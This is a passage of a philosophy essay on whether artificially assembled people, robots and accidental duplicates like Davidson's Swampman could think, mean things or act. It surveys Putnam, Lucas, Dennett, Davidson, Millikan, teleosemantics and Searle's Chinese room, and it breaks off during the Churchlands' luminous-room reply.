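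Putnam, who had heard a version of the argument from Ziff in conversation, doubted that it worked even against robots. Ziff's example was a flower that grows in your garden and turns out to be full of gears and vacuum tubes. You would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam agreed about the flower, but thought we judge plants by their structure because they don't do much. If something behaves like a person, the organisation of its behaviour should matter more. Otherwise, if two androids had the same psychology and design, we might have to call one conscious and the other a mere machine just because the first was soft and the second hard.

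Putnam thinks the question of whether a robot with hard parts is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". To explain why, he imagines that robots have built robots of their own, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows all about the ROBOTS' physical make-up and psychology, and still wonders whether they are conscious. Putnam sees no reason to think there is a further fact for the philosopher to find. It has to decide whether to treat the ROBOTS as fellow speakers, and until it does, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false. He says we are in the same position towards robots. He would rather count them as fellow speakers, because discriminating by the hardness of someone's parts seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

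This is hard to reconcile with original intentionality. If a robot means something by "rain" in its own right, it already did so before we decided to count it as one of us, and if it doesn't, our decision can only change how we use the word "means". Putnam would answer that this argument assumes there is a definite fact about whether the robot means anything, which is what he questions. There is much less to decide about the synthesised people, because they share both our psychology and our chemistry, while Putnam's robots needn't share our chemistry. Putnam himself reports that most philosophers can't believe that other people, who are like us in both respects, might lack consciousness.

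### Lucas's second way of making minds

The philosopher J. R. Lucas believed that no machine could be a mind, but that people might one day build a mind. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are fixed sets of assumptions and rules for proving things. For any such system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved the formula, it would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove the formula, which is therefore true.

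Lucas says that a machine is a formal system in physical form, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it can't produce as true but that we can see is true. He infers that no machine is a complete model of a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes many objections. Paul Benacerraf, for example, pointed out that if our minds do follow a formal system, it may be so complicated that we could never construct the formula for it. We might then be machines with the same limitation.

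Lucas considers a suggestion by the mathematician Alan Turing that machines might change in kind once they were complicated enough, as a nuclear pile does above a critical size. He accepts that a vast system of valves and relays might stop being predictable, even in principle, and start doing intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. But he argues that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". Its builder would have created a mind, and there would be two ways to bring new minds into the world, by having children and by constructing very complicated systems.

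This can look like cheating. If a thing stops counting as a machine as soon as it thinks, then "machines cannot think" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and an engineer cannot learn from it what she can build. Lucas himself says that by this stage his thesis is becoming a matter of conceptual analysis.

But Lucas defines a machine without mentioning thinking. On his definition, we can understand what a machine does as a whole from what its parts do, and each part either does what its initial state and construction determine or picks at random from a fixed set of options. The claim that nothing of this sort can think isn't true by definition, and an engineer could challenge it. She could open the cabinet and check whether every relay was behaving like an ordinary relay. If they all were, and the thing still did mathematics and argued as well as Lucas, he would have to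 show where it failed, and for that he would need the argument from Gödel. His claim becomes empty only if he decides from the conversation that the thing is thinking and infers from this alone that the relays can't explain it.

Lucas agrees with his opponents on the question of being made. He says the dispute over mechanism is about how minds operate, not how they come into being. If ordinary human brains aren't machines in his sense, the assembled woman's brain presumably isn't either.

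### Dennett's survival robot

So far everyone has assumed that human beings have purposes of their own. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) asks what happens to this assumption if we apply the argument from borrowed purposes consistently.

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule for some four hundred years. The capsule needs constant power. You could install it in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but then nobody could move it if a road came through. So you put it inside a giant robot. You can't steer while you're asleep, and you can't count on your descendants to take an interest, so the robot must find its own energy, notice danger and make its own plans. If other people do the same, their robots will compete with yours for supplies, and yours will need to know when to form an alliance.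 It may take on projects that last a century. Some of them may be foolish, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

According to the argument from borrowed purposes, this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because it exists only to preserve you. Dennett points out that biologists say something very similar about us. Richard Dawkins calls us "survival machines" for our genes. Genes can't respond to danger themselves, but natural selection has produced bodies and brains whose responses tend to preserve the genes. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, as the robot's can differ from yours. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived because of what the robot is for, ours is derived too, from natural selection.

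He accepts that our own thoughts are therefore in the same position as the states of the drinks machine in Panama. We would have no special authority about what we mean. And if two accounts of why natural selection favoured a mechanism were equally good, nothing else would settle which account of our thoughts was right.

Philosophers were slow to take this up. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, says he was dumbfounded that they dismissed it as too radical, when the biology wasn't controversial. But one can accept the biology and still question the word "derived". A postcard gets its meaning from a writer who means something by it, whereas natural selection doesn't mean anything. Dennett insists that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and he asks how our literal intentionality could depend on something whose intentionality is only metaphorical. He answers that selection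 can still favour a structure for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because they thump. That may be enough to give hearts a function, and perhaps even to give thoughts a content. But in that case our intentionality comes from our history and isn't borrowed from anyone.

Dretske gave Dennett a different answer in correspondence. He thought that people could in principle make an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. The survival robot's states start with only the functions that its engineers assigned to them, but may gain functions that nobody assigned as the robot learns from its surroundings. On this view, the assembled person would lack original intentionality on her first morning because she was new, and an identical woman who had come together by accident would lack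 it for the same reason.

### Baker on why machines can't act

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act at all. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her reasoning, which we can simplify as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. No machine can have such a perspective.
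4. So no machine can be an agent.

Baker adopts an account of intention on which to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it." The "I" matters because no name or description can replace it. Oedipus demands that someone find Laius's killer, without realising that he himself is the killer. He could collect facts about the killer for years and still not think "It was me." Baker infers that no amount of third-person information compels the step to first-person knowledge. She says computers can only transform separate pieces of input according to rules, so they can never take that step. It would follow that a computer can't lie or make a promise.

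Baker's argument applies only to machines that people design and program, and that work by rules of this kind. The synthesised people have brains that work as ours do, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt that these people can act. In a 2008 paper, she even says that being made for a purpose isn't a sign of deficiency in artefacts.

Berkich thinks Baker's requirements for having an intention are too strict. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would be caught by the sabre-toothed tiger. Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a suitable want and belief cause the action in the right way. The last condition rules out accidents. Suppose a man who wants to go to England boards a plane to London, Ontario, believing that it is going to London, England, and a hijacker diverts it to England.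 His want and belief led to his arrival, but only by accident. Davidson's account doesn't mention an "I". The agent has to represent itself somehow, but perhaps only as a dog does when it wants a bone and goes to where it buried one. Baker later allowed that dogs and infants have a rudimentary first-person perspective, which is enough for a minimal kind of agency.

Berkich also objects that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a toy car steered by a notched disk. Somebody has to cut the notches, and each disk produces one route. Modern machines can gather information their programmers never had. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but mapped the ground and worked out their own routes. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention-forming.

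The objection about intentions is the stronger of the two. Baker could answer the other one by saying that what a rover learns from its cameras is still third-person information, even if the rover gathered it itself. But a baby comes to think "I" by growing a brain and a body with which she can think about herself, not by collecting facts about a certain baby until she infers that it must be her. So Baker may be right that you can't give something a first-person perspective by telling it things, but it doesn't follow that you can't build something that has one.

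### A person designed for one act

Even if the woman in the wood has her own wants and thinks of them as hers, it is disturbing that somebody chose them. A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele shows why. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her world is deterministic, meaning that its state at any moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards, and she knows both. So she assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg cell, atom by atom. She has worked out that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who in thirty years will think carefully, judge that a certain act is best, and perform it, bringing about the event she wants. Ernie is sane and self-controlled, and Diana never interferes with him after creating the zygote.

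Many people feel that Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does. But it's hard to find a difference relevant to freedom between him and a neighbour in the same deterministic world whose zygote formed in the usual way. If there is none, nobody else in that world is free or responsible either. Those who think freedom is compatible with determinism must either find a difference or hold that Ernie is free.

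Neither side has reason to deny that Ernie thinks. Suppose Diana wants him to lend his brother some money. Her plan works only if Ernie has thoughts about his brother and about money, and comes to believe that the loan would help. Her foreknowledge seems to wrong him because he deliberates. Nobody worries that a mousetrap isn't free, even though it also does exactly what someone designed it to do, because it doesn't deliberate.

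In the discussion after Kenny's lecture, Lucas raised a more familiar case, a man hypnotised into throwing a piece of chalk. The man wants to throw it and does, but we wouldn't say that he was really free, and Kenny agreed. His desire to throw the chalk is still about the chalk.

Ernie's lack of freedom might still bear on what he means, because Kenny holds that only someone who can choose goals can give words a meaning, and perhaps Ernie never really chooses any. But Kenny says that a speaker must have the freedom to act because one wants to, which he thinks is compatible with determinism. He distinguishes this from the power to have acted otherwise, and leaves open whether a speaker also needs some version of that power. Ernie plainly acts because he wants to. If meaning also required a power that determinism rules out, then in a deterministic world Ernie's neighbours, whom no one designed,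 would mean nothing by their words either.

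## Whether thought depends on the past

Several philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends on the past of the thinker or of the thinker's ancestors. They therefore think it matters more that the assembled person has just woken up than that somebody made her. Ernie, by contrast, has thirty years in which to get to know his brother and spend money, so we don't need to ask how his thoughts come to be about them.

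Davidson, whose account of intention Berkich preferred to Baker's, held such a view. He also imagined two men who come into existence fully grown, one in a laboratory and one in a swamp, and seems to have judged them differently.

### Art

In "The Material Mind" (1973, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson imagines that scientists understand the human brain completely, down to the physics. They build a man called Art from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials, and he is physically indistinguishable from a human being inside and out. When a pin pricks him, he jumps away and makes a sound like "Ouch!", and his makers can explain every movement by the laws of physics.

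Davidson denies that the makers would therefore also know all about Art's mind. He accepts that each event in a person's mental life is also a physical event, and that physicists could describe it as one. But he thinks they will never find a physical description that fits every case of, say, believing that Beethoven died in Vienna, and fits nothing else. He compares this with a result in logic. A rich enough language may have a description for each of its true sentences, but if it is consistent it can't contain a predicate that applies to all the true ones and no others. (With such a predicate we could construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't.) So even if we can describe every case separately, we may not be able to describe what the cases have in common.

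The comparison shows only that such a gap is possible. Davidson thinks there is one in psychology because of how we find out what people believe. Suppose Art says "There's a whale." His makers could work out exactly which sights and sounds lead him to say it. But to know what he means, they would need to know whether he would take it back on learning that the animal wasn't a mammal, and for that they would need to know what he means by "mammal", and so on. They have to interpret everything he says and does together, assuming that he is mostly consistent and reasonable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thinks that standards of rationality are part of what makes something a belief and that physics has nothing corresponding to them. He concludes that no strict law could connect beliefs with physical states.

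Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, agrees that psychology doesn't reduce to physics, but thinks Davidson exaggerates the contrast. Much of modern physics is statistical too, and psychology has statistical laws of its own. In one simple model, a child who hasn't yet grasped a concept has a fixed chance *c* of grasping it on each trial, and until then guesses correctly with probability *p*. The average chance of a correct answer on trial *n* is then

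*1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹*

If *p* is a half and *c* is a fifth, the chance has risen to about 80% by the fifth trial. Suppes applied this model to children learning mathematical concepts. It is a real law of learning, but to use it we must already have decided that the child's answers are about triangles, and Davidson thinks we can't make that kind of decision using physics.

Davidson says that to find out what Art thinks, we must stop regarding him as a machine we built and judge him as we would a man. What is inside him still matters, because if we found a radio receiver through which somebody else was moving him, we would no longer credit him with a mind. But Davidson says Art's being artificial "plays no essential part in the argument".

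### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines that he is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends and write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

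Davidson says that Swampman doesn't recognise Davidson's friends, because Swampman has never met them. Swampman also can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

Davidson can consistently say that Art may be thinking by now and that Swampman will think only later, even though Swampman would pass every test that Art passes. He never quite says that Art thinks. He writes that Art answered questions "(as it seems)", and that we would have as much reason to consider him a voluntary agent as anyone else "aside from the matter of provenance". Art has also been reacting to his surroundings for a while, whereas Swampman is new. In a note, Davidson says he isn't suggesting that an accidentally or artificially created object could not think. Swampman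 needs time to acquire a history of dealings with the world.

He can also keep supervenience, because he counts the past among the physical facts. In the paper about Art, he invents the term "supereclipse" for an eclipse of the moon that follows an eclipse of the sun within two weeks. Two lunar eclipses could look exactly alike even if only one was a supereclipse. Similarly, Swampman has the same physical structure as Davidson but a different past.

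Davidson's Swampman example is still in tension with his usual account of meaning, in which an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language works it out by matching remarks to the speaker's surroundings. *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was* describes an objection by the philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, that such an interpreter would understand Swampman without asking about his past. They think Davidson should give up the example, and he apparently came to regret inventing it. But interpretation takes time, and while the interpreter gathers evidence, Swampman encounters the things he seems to talk about. The conflict is therefore serious only for his first hours or days.

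*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was* argues that the story makes no sense. Swampman's brain would register that he was standing where Davidson stood, while his eyes showed him another part of the swamp. He would be too confused, perhaps even insane, to go home calmly and write articles. The assembled woman might well be confused too, if she seemed to remember going to bed in another city. But a person who is confused about where she is has believed she was somewhere else, so the confusion would be a sign that she was thinking.

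### The argument from missing contact

We can set out Davidson's reasoning as follows:

1. What a thought is about depends on the thinker's past causal contact with things.
2. A new duplicate has had no causal contact with anything.
3. So a new duplicate does not yet have thoughts about anything.

The main support for the premise about contact is a thought experiment that Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is some other compound instead of H2O. Davidson calls it "twater". A woman on Earth and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth each pick up a glass and say "Here's a glass of water." Neither knows any chemistry. Putnam thinks that both speak truly, because they learned the word from different liquids, so the woman on Earth means water by it and her twin means twater. If someone secretly switched them overnight, both would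 be wrong the next time they said it. Human bodies contain water, so the women couldn't be exact duplicates, but the story works as well with aluminium.

Davidson thinks that if sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to accept a sentence, then that sentence probably means something like "There's the moon." We can learn the word from other people without ever seeing the moon, but he holds that all thought and language must rest somewhere on direct contact of this kind.

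Many philosophers concluded from Twin Earth that thoughts aren't wholly in the head. Davidson replies with a comparison to sunburn. Skin is sunburned only if the sun burned it. If a lamp left someone else's skin in exactly the same condition, it wouldn't be sunburn, yet sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a belief about rain can be a state of the brain, even though it is about rain only because of what caused it. So a materialist can accept that what a thought is about depends on the past without supposing that thoughts are partly outside the body. Davidson also doesn't have to deny that the same causes have the same effects, since a lamp and the sun can have the same effect on skin without both causing sunburn.

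But the comparison also suggests that the past matters little. Both burns hurt, and a doctor would treat them the same way. Davidson coins the word "sunnishburn" for a burn of this kind, whatever caused it. Someone might similarly say that Swampman has states that differ from beliefs only in their past, and that whether to call them beliefs is a question about words.

Twin Earth also supports less than the argument needs. It shows that past contact can determine which of two liquids a thought is about, but not that a thinker with no past contact can't think about anything. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that a laboratory-made duplicate of a man called John couldn't think about Plato, having no connection with him. But he says that a brain in a vat that duplicated Einstein's would hardly belong in the same category as a cactus. He argues that a being with no past connection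 to things could still think that a four-legged creature was moving about, because having the concept of a leg only requires knowing what legs do. He says it would also be as good at mathematics as the person it duplicated.

Davidson could reply that we also get our concepts of movement and number from contact with things. Perhaps we do, but Putnam's story doesn't show that this is the only way we could have got them. The conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts at all is therefore much less secure than the conclusion that he has none about Davidson's friends.

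Davidson's view also implies that if you had come into existence in your bed last night, by an accident like Swampman's, you would not now be thinking. But you can surely be more certain that you are thinking than that you existed yesterday. Davidson might answer that anyone who really wonders about this must have a past, so you do know that you existed yesterday. But this answer would also refute the suggestion that the world began last night, and it seems too easy a way to do that.

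### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics gives the past a different role. On these theories, what a state is about depends on what it, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, was selected to do. The usual example is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, its eyes send a signal to its brain, and its tongue shoots out. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it.

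We naturally say that the frog has made a mistake. But if the signal were about whatever causes it, it would be about both flies and pellets, and the frog could never be wrong. Teleosemantics explains the mistake by looking at the frog's ancestors, which survived and bred because signals of this kind led them to eat flies. Swallowing pellets would not have helped them. So the signal is about flies, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

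Supporters of the approach disagree about what determines a state's meaning. Dretske starts from information. He holds that a state represents something if it has the function of indicating that thing. Selection can give this function to a frog's signal, and learning can give it to a belief. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes Millikan's objection that carrying information can't be a sign's function, because a sign's function is one of its effects, while whether it carries information depends on how it was caused. She looks instead at what uses the signal. The frog's tongue and stomach have benefited from the signal only when food was there, so she takes it to mean food.

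David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* also looks at the users of a signal, such as monkeys that hear alarm calls. The monkeys run into the trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses help them survive when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively, so the calls represent those predators. Karen Neander looks at the frog's visual system, which was selected to respond to small, dark, moving things. On her account, the signal means that such a thing is present, so the frog sees the pellet correctly and is just unlucky that it isn't food.

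Suppose lightning makes a frog that snaps at a fly and then at a pellet, just as an ordinary frog would. It has no ancestors whose meals could explain why it has this signal, so on all of these accounts the signal isn't about anything and neither snap is a mistake. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, says the same about Swampman. She argues that nothing settles whether he is using his brain correctly. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think.

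Many people find this incredible, and some take it as a refutation of teleosemantics. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, replies that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, as chemists did when they said that water is H2O, rather than describing what people ordinarily mean by "function". People who mistake fool's gold for gold may still understand the word "gold", and people who think that Swampman's heart has a function are making the same kind of mistake. His heart has all the signs of a function, which are reliable in the real world, but it lacks the underlying history.

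Her theory has the advantage of explaining how something can have a function it can't perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. If functions depended only on what a thing can do now, it would be hard to say what the diseased heart was failing to do. A drawback is that, on her theory, if the lightning had created Swampman with a heart that didn't pump, nothing would be wrong with that heart.

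Dretske accepts this sort of result. He imagines that a storm in a junkyard produces a duplicate of his Toyota, and argues that the duplicate's fuel gauge couldn't be broken, because it was never supposed to measure anything. Neander compares Swampman with a "swampcow", which, like the laboratory-made kangaroo, has the wrong ancestors for its species. She thinks philosophers shouldn't correct biologists about this. Papineau, like Millikan, treats teleosemantics as an empirical theory. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* agrees that if the theory is empirical, we should distrust our intuitions about Swampman before we distrust the theory.

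Peters (2014) reports in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that a number of supporters of teleosemantics dismiss Swampman because he is fictitious and their theory concerns only real organisms. This reply would fail if a laboratory succeeded in assembling a person, because she would be a real organism and the theory would have to account for her.

Millikan also considers whether the dispute is merely about words. She recalls William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to face him. Whether he has gone round the squirrel depends only on what we mean by "round". Millikan thinks the dispute over Swampman is about more than words. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of genes from common ancestors and selection has removed many of the changes. We can learn about people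 from other people for the same reason. But Swampman is like us only by coincidence, so the science of human psychology doesn't apply to him.

This seems right about human psychology, but it doesn't settle whether Swampman thinks. Searle's Martians wouldn't belong to our species either, and human psychology might tell us very little about them. The forum post *Teleosemantics &amp; Swampman* suggests that we can choose what meaning depends on. If we want Swampman's states to mean something, we can tie meaning to how well his structure suits its surroundings, and if we don't, we can tie it to the process that produced the structure. Both criteria lead to the same result for ordinary frogs, so frogs give us no reason to prefer one to the other.

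### A copy is not an accident

Despite their apparent similarity, the assembled person may differ from Swampman in a way that matters a great deal on Millikan's theory. Swampman came about by coincidence, but a laboratory might copy the assembled person from a living woman.

Millikan says a thing can have what she calls a proper function in two main ways. It can be a reproduction of earlier things that did something useful, and exist partly because they did it. Or it can be produced by something that has a function of its own and normally performs it by making things of this kind. An accidental double, which Millikan says "is not a reproduction of anything", meets neither condition.

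Roughly, in her 1984 account, one thing reproduces a feature of another if it has that feature because the other does, so that a change in the original would have made a matching change in the copy. A photocopy reproduces a letter, since different words in the letter would have put different words on the copy. Swampman resembles Davidson but doesn't reproduce him, because if Davidson had had a scar on his chin, the lightning would still have made Swampman without one.

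If her makers scan a woman and build what they find, the assembled person passes this test, because they would have given her a scar if the woman had had one. Her heart also exists partly because hearts pump blood. Otherwise the woman would not have had one to copy, and the makers would not have wanted one. So by Millikan's definition, the copied heart is for pumping blood and the copied eyes are for seeing.

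The same reasoning applies to thoughts. Millikan says that when a man thinks about his wife, she is normally part of the reason he is disposed to think about her. If the scanned woman has a husband, he is part of the reason her copy is disposed to think about him, since he helped shape the brain that the makers copied. The copy's belief that she had married him would be false, but it would still be about him.

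Davidson would presumably object that copying isn't learning. But suppose a surgeon replaces damaged cells in your brain with new ones connected exactly as the old ones were. We wouldn't expect you to have to relearn a word before you could mean anything by it, and it is hard to see why copying the whole brain should be different in principle. Dretske might still insist that a belief must come from the believer's own learning.

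The makers might also design the brain without copying anyone. Kuczynski considers the suggestion that their own knowledge of Plato and water would pass into the duplicate of John, and avoids it by supposing that a sandstorm put the duplicate together instead. But this removes the makers, whose knowledge distinguishes a laboratory from a swamp. Engineers who connect the word "rain" to the sight of rain do so because they, or their teachers, have seen it. Millikan would say that the connections could get their function from the engineers' purposes. This may look like borrowed meaning again, but on her theory our own new thoughts also get their functions from the mechanisms that produce them.

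A person grown from an artificial cell can also inherit functions through copying. If chemists copy a human genetic sequence into her first cell, her genes are reproductions of ours, even though the cell didn't come from a parent. Her eyes and brain then have the functions that selection gave to human eyes and brains. If the chemists had hit on the sequence by chance, she would lack those inherited functions, as Swampman does, even though she developed gradually and he appeared all at once.

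### What duplicates could share

Internalists about content think that at least some of what a person thinks depends only on what is going on inside her now. Davidson quotes one of them, Searle, as saying that meanings are in the head because "there is nowhere else for them to be". Others divide thoughts into two parts. The women on Earth and Twin Earth are thinking about different liquids, but perhaps both are thinking of the clear stuff that comes out of taps. Philosophers call this shared part *narrow content*, and Swampman would have it too.

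Millikan doubts that a creature's present structure could fix what its thoughts are about. The assembled woman is disposed to apply the word "rain" to rain, but also to apply it when a gardener's sprinkler hits the window. If her dispositions are supposed to make the word about rain, we need a reason to count the sprinkler as a mistake. That means saying which conditions are normal for using the word, and Millikan thinks we can do this only by appealing to history. In her own example, Swampman sees Davidson's sister-in-law Elise in the garden, takes her for Davidson's wife and never finds out. What he actually does can't show which woman his thought is about. If we ask what he would do in other situations, someone has to choose the situations, and decide, for example, whether to include a world in which the wife wears a perfect disguise.

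Supporters of *phenomenal intentionality* have an answer that doesn't rely on dispositions. They hold that experience is by nature about things. Terence Horgan and John Tienson give the example of seeing a picture that hangs crookedly. Anyone with exactly the same experience, even a brain in a vat, would seem to see a crooked picture, and we could ask whether there really was one. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* likewise holds that what our senses represent depends on what is inside us, and that this rules out theories such as Millikan's.

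On this view, if the assembled woman is conscious, her first look out of the window already presents drops falling through the air, and this experience can be accurate or inaccurate whatever her past. That seems more plausible than saying that nothing looks any way to her at all. But the view doesn't fully account for what she appears to mean when she says "It is raining." Her experience could be the same whether the drops came from a cloud or from a film crew's hoses. To mean rain in particular, she must connect the experience with clouds and weather, and it is unclear how much of that connection could come from experience alone.

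### The first day and the first year

Davidson doesn't say how long Swampman would need before his words had meaning. His account suggests that the time would vary from one word to another. A newly assembled woman might use the word "window" while facing one, and by the evening she may have looked through it and opened it. She could acquire the meaning of "rain" in the first wet week. To acquire the meaning of "Plato", she would have to talk to somebody or read a book. She would learn much faster than a baby because she already has the right habits of speech and needs only to use them around the things the words refer to.

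In later work Davidson added that a creature alone couldn't show whether it was reacting to a table or to something at the surface of its skin. Only a second person, who responds to both the table and the creature, can pick out the table as the thing they are both reacting to. If so, a woman whose makers left her alone in a locked room might take much longer to start thinking.

The table below applies each view to both people. The grown person's first day starts at birth, and the assembled person's starts when she wakes. The table assumes that the laboratory copied the grown person's genes from a human being and the assembled person's whole body from a living woman.

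| View | Grown, first day | Grown, after a year | Assembled, first day | Assembled, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No thoughts | No thoughts until she can talk | No thoughts | Thoughts about what she has met or heard of |
| Dretske | Perhaps perceptions, but no beliefs | Simple beliefs | No beliefs | Beliefs from her own learning |
| Millikan, Neander and Papineau | Perceptions, few if any beliefs | Simple beliefs | Probably beliefs, through copying | Beliefs |
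| Internalists | Whatever a newborn's brain allows | Simple beliefs | Many beliefs, at least in narrow content | Many beliefs |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Whatever a newborn's experience presents | Simple perceptions and thoughts | Perceptions and some thoughts | Perceptions and many thoughts |

So on every view, the assembled person would have some thoughts after a year. On the teleosemantic views, an accidental duplicate such as Swampman would at first lack thoughts that the assembled person has, and how soon he acquired them would depend on what counts as selection. Papineau and others think that a brain can select among its own connections during learning, keeping those that prove useful. If so, Swampman might acquire beliefs within the year. On a stricter view, his learning mechanisms must themselves have a history of natural selection, so a year of practice wouldn't be enough.

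Davidson's view has the oddest result, since it credits the assembled person with thoughts after a year but denies them to an ordinary one-year-old. As Suppes explains, Davidson holds that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief, which requires language. Suppes objects that babies learning to crawl soon form beliefs about what they can and can't manage, long before they say their first words. He also finds it hard to see how a child could acquire a first belief if each belief depends on so many others. A one-year-old who has crawled into the same table leg several times and now goes round it seems to believe that it is there, and she has the kind of past with table legs that Davidson says Swampman lacks.

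## Which features of an organism would have to be copied

So far the laboratory has copied everything. To make a thinking thing more easily, somebody would need to know which features of a human organism matter for thinking, and "the same structure" could mean several things.

Copying an organism could mean using the same matter. The individual atoms would not have to be the same, because a human body keeps exchanging atoms with its food and the air, but perhaps a thinker needs the same kinds of molecule. Copying could instead mean reproducing the organisation, so that each part affects the others as its human counterpart would, whatever the parts are made of. Or perhaps the copy has to be alive, and to feed and repair itself. A frozen brain would have the same matter but would not be alive, while an electronic brain might have the same organisation without being alive or made of the same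 matter.

Functionalists think that organisation is what matters, because they take a mental state to be whatever plays a certain causal role. For them, pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that makes a creature wince and try to get away. Many functionalists go further and say that the organisation that matters is a computer program, and Searle's best-known argument is against them. Biological naturalists, such as Searle, think that minds come from particular biological processes, and that anything else with a mind would need processes equally able to produce one.

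### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale worked on programs that answered questions about short stories. In an example that Searle gives, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person would answer no, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it contained general information about restaurants. Some people concluded that the program understood the story.

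Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He knows no Chinese. Somebody locks him in a room and passes in batches of Chinese writing, with English rules that identify the symbols purely by their shapes and tell him which ones to pass back. One batch gives background information, another tells a story and the last asks questions about it, but he doesn't know this, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also give him English stories and questions about them. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands the English stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

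Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer program is purely a matter of handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, so that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, for content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

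The Chinese room is meant to support the premise that form isn't enough for content. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese, since he is running it.

He claims only that, if a computer understands something, the program can't be the whole reason. He accepts that some computers can think, because our brains think and are also computers in the trivial sense that a computer could simulate them at some level. He also allows that the program could talk perfectly.

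### Does the room understand?

An obvious reply is that Searle is only part of the system. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head doesn't understand Chinese either. Perhaps the whole system, made up of Searle, the rule book and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't.

Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and all the symbols, then does the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is now inside him and he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as a heart's weight of about 300 grams. If the memorised system is a part of Searle, it might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

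His other answer is better. He compares the part of him that handles English with the part that supposedly understands Chinese. In English, he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese part has only rules for which squiggle follows which, and nothing that connects the squiggles to hamburgers. If a program and good answers were enough for understanding, he thinks we would have to say that his stomach understands too, since digestion can also be described as information processing. So the systems reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding, but it gives us no reason to think that the system understands.

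Searle considers the objection that the computer might understand hamburgers if it were connected to them, for example by controlling a robot with a camera and arms. He replies that he could do this computer's job too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but to him they would all be shapes. He adds that anyone who asks for a camera has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding.

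The concession is real, and it matters to philosophers like Davidson, who think words get their meaning through contact with things. But Searle's ignorance of where the symbols come from proves little about the robot, because a person can understand what they see even though no single cell at the back of the brain knows that its signals come from the eyes.

### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that this shows anything about symbols in general. They explain why with an imaginary argument set in the 1860s, just after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

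A critic of Maxwell might have told him to stand in a dark room and wave a magnet. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the critic would expect the room to light up. When it stayed dark, the critic would conclude that electricity and magnetism aren't enough for light.

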